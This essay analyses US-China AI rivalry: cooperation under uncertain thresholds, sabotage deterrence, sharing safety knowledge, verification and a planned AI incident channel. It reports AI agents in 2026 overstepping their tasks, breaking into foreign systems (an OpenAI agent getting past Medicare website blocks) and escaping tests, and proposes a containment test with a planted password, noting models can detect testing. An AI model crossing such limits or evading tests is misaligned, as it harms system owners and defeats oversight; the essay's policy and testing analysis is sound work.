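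The payoffs explain most of the difference. If a group needs 150 chips and the other nine students buy 15 each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Every chip also earns each student €0.05, so its total value is €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. An expensive chip costs €1, so a student who buys one loses €0.80 on average, even though the group as a whole gains.

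The students were also less likely to keep their promises when they didn't know the threshold. About four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when they knew it.

Less uncertainty about the threshold might be enough to restore cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour depended strongly on how wide the range of possible thresholds was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that earlier research also found people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

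Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all. If two governments disagree about the danger, the less worried one may decide for both by building such a system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". The red lines that Chinese and Western scientists have proposed could help by giving governments a definite limit to agree on, but only if both believe crossing it is dangerous.

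### Ten students and two governments

Two governments have some advantages over the ten students when it comes to cooperating. A student who bought a chip kept only a tenth of the benefit to the group. If two countries face equal harm, each keeps half the benefit of its own precautions, so it has less reason to leave the work to the other. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that if avoiding a catastrophe requires large emitters such as China and the United States to act, each has an interest in acting once it is confident that enough others will. Governments also negotiate for years and can respond to each other's actions, while the students bought their chips only once.

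The size of the possible loss also matters. If each student had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, every expensive chip after the hundredth would have been worth buying, even with the threshold uncertain. A government that believes an AI disaster would be that bad compared with what it would give up by being careful has a reason to be careful, even if it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins.

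On the other hand, the students had no quarrel with each other, had equal amounts to lose, knew the exact odds and learned afterwards what everyone had contributed. Governments usually have none of these advantages. So the experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation, but the failure of all 20 groups is a poor guide to how often two governments would fail.

### Reasons to hide an accident

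Rivals can also fail to cooperate because they hide the accidents that would show them both how large the danger is. If two countries each have five near-disasters and conceal them, each government knows of only five of the ten and may think such events are half as common as they are.

One reason is that a state may want to avoid blame. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow said they had eaten contaminated meat. Admitting the leak would have exposed a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

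A government may also want to hide what it can build. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. American officials believed Russia had been recovering an experimental nuclear-powered missile. Russia gave few details, and several of its radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international network that detects nuclear tests.

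Both motives apply to AI. A useful accident report would have to explain what the system did and how it got past its safeguards, and those details could show a rival that a new ability was possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even proof that a technology works can lead rivals to compete harder.

A government has more reason to hide an accident when it is less likely to be caught. Suppose it would receive 20 units of blame for admitting an accident and 50 for being caught hiding it. It would expect less blame from hiding the accident if the chance of being caught was below 40%. Chernobyl's radioactive cloud made discovery almost certain, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave nothing to connect it to its country of origin.

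### Sabotage instead of agreement

A government that can't trust its rival to be careful could try to stop the rival's project instead. The best-known case for this is "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

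The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state about to build AI far more capable than people would endanger its rivals, because it could either use the system to dominate them or lose control of a system that might then harm everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop it, first by spying and covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, if necessary, by physical attacks on data centres.

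*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects, so neither side could expect to win by racing ahead. It called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and said it already existed. The paper recommended that governments make the threat clear in advance and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, which it described as a common interest of the rival powers.

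The threat of sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require rival states to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a penalty for cheating, and each state can carry out sabotage by itself. Fudenberg and Koh describe the threat as a possible way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China, so it could support an agreement as well as replace one.

Critics doubt that governments would know enough about each other's AI projects to deter dangerous ones by threatening to attack them. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued in 2025 that each side would have trouble judging how close the other was to building dangerous AI, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Nuclear deterrence requires less intelligence gathering because a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it would almost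 certainly notice. To stop a dangerous AI project, a state would have to attack first, based on an estimate of its rival's progress.

Sabotage may also delay a rival without stopping it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

The threat of sabotage could also make accidents more dangerous. If both sides expect sabotage, a power failure at a data centre looks like an attack, and a laboratory that has lost control of a system may blame foreign agents first. Governments would also have more reason to hide and scatter their projects, making it harder for each to see what the other was doing. A government might accept these risks if it were sure its rival was about to cause a catastrophe, but it would rarely have good reason to be so sure.

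### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Several other American AI leaders soon supported him. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging Washington to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Others have long argued that a country that slows down lets its rival overtake it.

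In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise this last argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument because they think its supporters overestimate the value of winning and underestimate how much racing increases the risks. They also argue that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, so a government can't treat its rival's speed as fixed.

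The dispute over slowing down depends heavily on whether the other side would slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a period of very rapid progress. If they race, they complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt a common limit on the computing power each uses to make its AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

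The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's worked example, so Gan's results can't show how dangerous real AI development is. But they help explain why a voluntary promise may not slow a race. On 29 September, six American companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would leave each company's reasons for racing unchanged.

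A joint slowdown would also affect the two governments unequally, because it would tend to preserve the American lead. Beijing could reasonably demand something in return, most obviously access to advanced American chips, but Washington fears that these would strengthen China's military. The two governments are already negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so they could in principle offer each other trade concessions instead.

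### Each government's case in November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

*Racing to the Precipice* offers some support for American controls on chip exports to China. In its model, a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. When each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. If chip controls keep China further behind, American companies have less reason to cut corners, but they may not use the extra time for safety.

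The controls could also make China less careful. Stafford and colleagues found that a follower takes the greatest risks when it is hostile and capable enough to have some chance of winning. In a laboratory experiment, players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). The controls could make this problem worse if they leave China a few months behind, though they might avoid it if they leave China hopelessly behind.

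Beijing's opposition to a slowdown also makes sense. American controls are already slowing China down, and a joint slowdown would add a second restriction on top of them. China also can't be sure that a more powerful United States would treat it well. It may still be concerned about accidents, since it called for more coordination on AI safety in its account of the Shenzhen meeting.

Trump has a reasonable argument for opposing global regulation of AI, because rules that nobody can enforce would mainly restrain the countries that obey them. Global rules could also give states with no advanced AI a say in how fast American companies develop theirs. He hasn't ruled out every agreement with China. After the summit, Frudd reports, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

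Bessent told CNBC that the AI race and the promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions were "two very different" matters. That is true of precautions that barely slow development, such as isolating AI agents during tests or requiring a person to approve a nuclear launch, but not of months of extra testing, because a company that waits may lose its lead. Separating safety from competition lets the two governments agree now on the precautions that cause little delay, but the slower ones may matter most for preventing a loss of control.

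## Which safety knowledge can rivals share without arming each other?

A government could make its rival's AI systems safer by explaining how it makes its own systems safe, but the explanation might also help the rival compete. For example, developers have people rate a chatbot's answers, then train it towards the answers people prefer. This makes the chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but also much more useful. Explanations can also reveal weaknesses. If a laboratory describes how its AI agents escaped from a test, its rival learns both what to guard against and where that laboratory's defences are weak.

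The two-state model gives a rough rule for when sharing is worthwhile. Suppose A shares a method that lowers each state's expected loss by H and also gives B an advantage worth G to B. A gains H, but it counts B's whole gain, H + G, against itself at the rivalry weight r. So A should share if

H − r(H + G) > 0, or G < H(1 − r)/r.

If H is 50, A should share as long as B's extra advantage is worth less than 200 at r = 0.2, less than 50 at r = 0.5 and less than 12.5 at r = 0.8. The limits would be lower if B could use the advantage to hurt A directly. So even a very hostile government can gain from sharing, but only if the method does little except prevent accidents.

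### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe. The first were little more than combination locks, but later ones sat deep inside the weapon and disabled it after too many wrong guesses.

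The Americans had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many people as one launched on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes in *Keep your enemies safer* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024) how the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

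Sharing still carried some risk. A government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons among more units and keep them readier to fire, so better locks might also have made Soviet weapons more threatening. The Americans seem to have considered an unauthorised launch the greater danger.

In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, but President Clinton's administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, according to a 2007 report in the *New York Times*. The money paid for training and detection equipment, among other things, but the United States did not share its locks. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

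### Why the United States shared with some rivals and not others

According to Ding, what it takes to share a safety technology depends on how complicated it is. A government can share a simple device by describing it. A complicated device requires knowledge that engineers have gained through practice and never fully written down. To share that knowledge, they have to work with the other side's engineers for some time, and the two groups need to know each other well enough to judge what they can explain without giving away secrets. Political will is therefore not enough to share the more advanced technologies.

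American cooperation with Russia after the Cold War fits this explanation. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions at test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan, to try out ways to check a treaty that limited such tests. Many of the same laboratories worked together in the 1990s to protect Russian nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had a much shorter relationship, which broke down in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

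There are only a few such cases, and they differ in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was poorer and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and Americans feared its nuclear material would end up on the black market. Any of these facts could explain why the United States helped.

If Ding is right, though, the two countries' current technical ties matter a great deal. Their nuclear ties have weakened. The United States helped China build a nuclear security centre, but NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, thinks high-level collaboration on a similar facility would now be "exceedingly difficult". Ties in AI research are stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. China has also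 been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign authors. The researchers who collaborate are mainly at universities and may not know how the leading companies test their newest systems.

### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint research on AI safety could harm a state that takes part:

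- It could make the most capable AI systems more capable everywhere, when the state would rather have had the improvement to itself.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state.
- It could expose other secrets. Researchers who estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for example, may need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could let the rival do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

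They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its computers | Inspectors see secret hardware, or a backdoor lets one side fake compliance | Less challenging |
| **Protocols:** agreed procedures and best practices | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
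| **Infrastructure:** shared computers and research software | A partner uses it to build more capable AI, or tampers with it | More challenging |
| **Evaluations:** tests of what a system can do or tends to do | Test methods improve the rival's systems or reveal secrets | More challenging |

Verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than evaluations because they can mostly deal with things both sides already know. Protocols record existing good practice, and verification confirms existing claims, while an evaluation is meant to discover something new. Testers trying to find the most a model can do use methods that can also improve it in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This raised performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets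 anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress.

The verdicts are less useful for choosing particular projects, because each area contains both safe and risky work. Software for running tests reveals little even though it counts as infrastructure, and a test for biased answers is much less sensitive than a test of hacking skill. Designing chips that can prove how they have been used counts as verification, but it could require each side to reveal a lot about its hardware.

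Bucknall and colleagues also chose to compare only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. The least risky projects may also be the least useful. Two governments could, for example, spend years agreeing on vocabulary without making any AI system safer.

Later work is a little more optimistic about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Bucknall and colleagues but includes some risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation would benefit both sides. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information. Exchanging a test also gives away little if the other side already uses it, and Chinese and Western test methods may be converging. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses some of the same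 methods as American and British testers.

### From definitions to model weights

Officials preparing for talks need to know which items they can share. Four kinds often come up: incident definitions, test protocols, test results and model internals. On any one subject, each usually reveals more than the one before.

A shared definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing, and it would let each country keep records that the other could use. Negotiating the definition might reveal a little, because if a government insists on leaving out break-ins by military agents, the other side may conclude that it has such agents.

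Rivals can generally share test protocols without arming each other, because instructions for testing an AI system don't explain how to build one. The exceptions are tests of dangerous knowledge. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need a marking scheme that describes what good help looks like, and that scheme could itself be useful to a terrorist.

Test results show how capable a system is and where it fails. Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI agent escaped from a closed test through a flaw in widely used software. A rival could then fix the flaw in its own systems or attack systems that still have it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that organisations sharing such information decide in advance what they will share, limit who sees the sensitive parts and allow its use only for reducing risks. Companies can write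 these rules into contracts, but no court could enforce them against a rival government. So a government should share a result only if it would accept the rival using it for any purpose.

The most sensitive part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Probably no safety benefit would persuade either government to hand over the weights of its best secret model. Sharing weights is less of a concern for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can already download.

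Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could instead develop common standards for protecting model weights from theft. Both would benefit if criminals found it harder to steal a dangerous model. But a government that hopes to steal its rival's weights has a reason not to help protect them, much as its spies may want software flaws left unfixed.

### A test of whether an agent keeps to its task

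A common test of whether an AI agent stays within its task is promising to share, since agents that went beyond their tasks caused the break-ins of 2026. One possible design draws on the case of the OpenAI agent that got past blocks on an Australian Medicare website. The tester builds a copy of a statistics website on a closed network and asks the agent to find out how much the government spent on a certain medicine, using only public pages. Some of the figures it needs are behind a login page, and the tester leaves a working password in a file that the agent is likely to open. The agent passes if it reports that it could not finish and fails if it logs in.

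The shared protocol would specify the type of task, how the instructions state the agent's limits, what counts as crossing them and how many times to run the test. Each country would build its own test websites and keep them secret. Otherwise, developers could train an agent to pass those tests without making it more careful elsewhere.

The number of runs matters because an agent may cross its limits only rarely. If it stays within them in all of 300 runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would cross them in less than 1% of such tests. After 3,000 clean runs, the figure falls to 0.1%. That may still not be enough, since an agent that crossed its limits in 0.1% of a million equally tempting tasks would do so 1,000 times. The real rate could also be higher than in tests, because models often detect when they are being tested.

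A weak agent may stay within its limits only because it can't get past them. The tester could check this by giving the agent permission to break in and seeing whether it succeeds. But if the barrier is difficult, the result shows how well the agent can hack, which a government would not want its rival to know. Leaving the password in plain sight mostly avoids this problem. Almost any agent could use the password, so an agent's choice not to use it is evidence of restraint and reveals little about its skill. Countries would still need harder tests, since an agent that ignores a password might exploit a subtler flaw, but they could keep those results secret.

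Even this test has some military value, because an intelligence agency would like a hacking agent that attacks only its assigned target. But running the test shows whether an agent keeps to its task, not how to train one that does. Developers in both countries already have strong commercial reasons to work on the problem, because customers don't want agents that break into other people's systems. The protocol and a summary of the easy test's results therefore seem safe to exchange, but each country should withhold the secret websites and the full records of what the agents did.

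### Checking the other side's precautions

A government has little reason to believe a summary of its rival's test results unless it can check them. Imperfect checks can still help. In the two-state model at r = 0.5, inspections that raised each state's yearly chance of discovering the other's carelessness from one in ten to three in ten would cut the weight each state must place on the future for cooperation to hold from 0.69 to 0.43.

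How much a check gives away depends on the claim.

| Claim | How the rival could check it | What the check could leak |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer has a test procedure** | Read it | Very little |
| **A model got the reported score** | Run the test on a sealed computer that releases only the score | The model or the test questions, if the seal fails |
| **Agents under test cannot reach the internet** | Visit the site and inspect the network | The site's layout and security weaknesses |
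| **No agent runs without monitoring** | Monitor every data centre where agents could run | Computing capacity, customers' data and military work |

The sealed computer relies on a technique called confidential computing. A special chip keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. A could load its model and B its secret test questions, and both would see only the score. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the technique potentially very useful for this. But both sides have to trust the chip, and Chinese and American officials would each worry that a chip from the other country had a backdoor. To guard against backdoors in jointly developed verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest building the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. That might help, but a flaw in a finished chip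 is harder to find than one in published software.

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that they are different colours. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If you are right 20 times in a row, he can be confident that you see a difference, because the chance of doing that by guessing is about one in a million. He still doesn't know which ball is red. Researchers have built proofs of this kind for AI models, such as proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. These proofs need a lot of extra computing, which makes them hard to use on the largest models.

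Neither technique can show that the developer uses the model it tested, or that it has no other model running elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to verify claims that cover every use of a model. Inspectors would need extensive access to data centres, and perhaps new chips or tamper-proof casings for existing ones. The paper recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement. It also expects low-tech methods to be critical if governments need to verify an agreement soon. For example, an engineer visiting a laboratory could check whether a test machine is connected to the internet without any new cryptography.

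The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, offers a precedent for limiting what inspectors see. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The arrangement worked for years, but the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, each after accusing the other of breaking the rules.

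The two countries could practise verification before they have an agreement to verify, as the American and Soviet scientists did in 1988. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting research on verification early, so that methods exist when governments need them. American and Chinese engineers could try out the sealed test on a model that anyone can download, to find out whether the method works before using it on a model with secrets to protect.

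### What the two governments have offered

Scott Bessent has repeatedly said he expects to exchange testing practices with China. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the planned protocol against misuse would cover best practices, and that the two countries could hold such talks "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September he said it was important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Boston 25 News, *Bessent*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that by 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release.

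President Trump has ruled out sharing the technology itself. On 26 September he said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI either, because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

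Bessent's offer is compatible with Trump's refusal to share advances, but it is harder to reconcile with his refusal to work on governing AI. Even the distinction between testing practices and technological advances could be hard to apply. A good test manual might explain how to isolate an agent during a test, which is a testing practice, but also include a trick for getting more out of a model, which is arguably a technological advance. American officials would have to review the manual line by line, and they might be very cautious if they thought the president disapproved.

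Bucknall and colleagues expect the leading state to be reluctant to cooperate because its rival has more to learn, whereas Bessent thinks the lead makes talks possible. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions. Both views could be right, since a leader has more secrets to lose but losing a few does it less harm. If Bessent and Chan are right, the Americans may become less willing to talk as China catches up, just as Chinese systems become able to cause worse accidents.

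Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit were general, but Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). That would be a discussion of protocols, one of the easier areas to cooperate on.

Some former American officials think the talks are worth having even without an agreement, because Washington would learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also mentions learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

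Her argument might reassure Americans who fear that talks only help China, but Chinese officials can read it too. They can also infer from an American question about a particular kind of failure that the Americans have seen it or are worried about it. If each side suspects that the other is looking for weaknesses, both will say least about their own failures, even though those would teach the other side the most about preventing accidents. This would be less of a problem in talks about how to run a test, because neither side has to admit that its own systems have failed one.

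## What would an AI incident channel between the United States and China have to do?

When Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, he and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two countries agreed to set one up nearly three years later. By early December 2026, they had said very little publicly about how it would work.

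### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Attendees said the Chinese side preferred to discuss export controls. Their account is probably fair, because China said in its own public summary that it had protested against American restrictions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

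Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says it did not seem very interested. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Foreign Policy* that the two governments held no formal talks on AI for the next two years. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI.

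That month Trump visited Beijing, and he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," Scott Bessent said, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan the following week without giving details. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the shared worry at this stage was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

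The first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent led the American side, Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and they discussed the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries announced the incident channel on 25 September, when Xi visited the White House. The plan had grown since May, from keeping models away from criminals to warning each other about accidents. News of the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had come out in between, which may explain the change.

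### Two texts for one channel

The White House and China's cabinet, the State Council, each published a short account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **What the channel is for** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
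| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council did not use it here. The difference probably doesn't matter much, since Trump's officials use the term for all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting a stray agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent. The two sides could prevent this if they defined an incident by what happened, without referring to the system's capability.

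Neither text defines "incident". United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, describes the channel in Chinese as being for major emergencies, which would exclude many of the accidents of 2026.

Trade talks are also an odd origin for an AI emergency line. One clear advantage is that Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention. But neither runs a military or a cyber emergency team. If the trade talks broke down, the two governments might also stop using the channel, just when they were most likely to misread an accident.

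### Shenzhen and the meeting of 27 November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he described as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", Frudd reports. The best-known result was the promise about military decisions. Neither leader seems to have said anything new about the channel.

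The two sides were to work out the details at the next session of the dialogue, set for 27 November, according to United Daily News. By 4 December there was no public sign that the session had taken place, been postponed or settled anything. That is some reason for doubt, because China's commerce ministry had announced the first session within a day of the end of the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the two governments might be saving an announcement for the presidents.

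The officials responsible for the channel will also have many other disputes to deal with. Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit near Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected topics. It also reports that parts of the two countries' trade truce run out on 10 January 2027 and that China will restrict exports of some robots from 29 December.

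### Which accidents deserve a warning?

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests a fairly low threshold for using the channel. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. In the same article, Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The breach of the Australian Medicare website would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

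Chan's threshold would keep the line free for emergencies, but a developer may know that its agent has entered a foreign network long before anyone knows how much harm it has done. If officials have to wait for proof of serious harm, the warning may arrive too late to be useful. A low threshold also gives both sides practice using the line, which is more likely to work in an emergency if it carries a few routine messages a month than if nobody has used it for five years.

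A scale could combine the two thresholds. Since 1990, nuclear regulators have rated accidents from 1 to 7 on an international scale, which lets a government report a small leak without causing alarm. With a similar scale for AI, governments might report harmless break-ins in a monthly summary, give notice within a day when an agent breaks into the computer systems of a hospital or power company, and call immediately if a break-in could cause deaths. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the news should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

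Experts from the two countries have already discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. An unofficial group of more than 30 people spent a round of talks on it in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked through particular scenarios to find out what each side meant by "loss of control". The group included Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Da Wei, the director of CISS. Their work doesn't bind either government, but officials could start from it.

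### Who answers, and what do they need to know?

The public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks each side would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulatory body. They would have to be on duty at all hours, because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in a day. The Australian agency that OpenAI emailed checked its inbox once a day.

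The American centre that exchanges missile notices with Russia is one model. Its staff work around the clock, know the other side's language and send most messages in agreed formats, so they don't have to draft anything under pressure. For AI, a first message might need only four things:

- when the agent got loose, and which foreign systems it seems to have reached
- the network addresses and accounts it is using, so that the other side can find it and block it
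- whether its operators have stopped it
- what the sender does not know yet, and when it will write again.

The message does not need to explain how the agent got past its safeguards, which the sender would probably want to keep secret. The reply may be more sensitive. If Chinese officials confirm that an agent reached the controls of a water system, they also tell the Americans that someone can reach those controls from abroad. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

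Officials can pass on only what companies tell them. Triolo therefore argues that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. California already has such a rule, but it generally gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state government, which has no direct channel to the Chinese government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule seems to concern mainly an operator's own network, so a Chinese developer might not have to report what its AI agent did in someone else's network.

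After an alert, the receiving side will have questions, and the people who can answer them work for the company whose agent caused the trouble. Duty officers therefore need to be able to reach the company's engineers at night. Lawyers will worry that a warning could be used against the side that sends it, so the two governments could agree in advance that sending one does not admit legal responsibility. Similarly, in American aviation since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA have usually escaped penalties for them.

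### When should a government believe a warning?

Suppose an AI agent from country A disables a hospital in country B. B's government can tell where the agent came from but not whether A sent it. Based on past experience, it estimates a 60% chance that the attack was deliberate, and it retaliates whenever its estimate is above 50%. With no channel, B retaliates. If this happened 100 times, B would retaliate for 60 attacks and 40 accidents.

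Now suppose the two countries have a channel. A sends a notice after 95% of accidents, but it also sends a false notice claiming an accident after 30% of attacks. In 100 cases, B receives 38 true notices and 18 false ones. When B gets a notice, the chance of an attack is 18 in 56, or 32%, and it holds back. B hears nothing in the other 44 cases, of which 42 are attacks. When it hears nothing, it therefore raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 95% and retaliates.

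B can err by punishing an accident or by letting an attack pass. It retaliates when it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50%, which implies that it considers the two mistakes equally bad. The channel cuts its mistakes from 40 in 100 cases to 20, made up of two punished accidents and 18 attacks that it lets pass. So B benefits from the channel even though A often lies.

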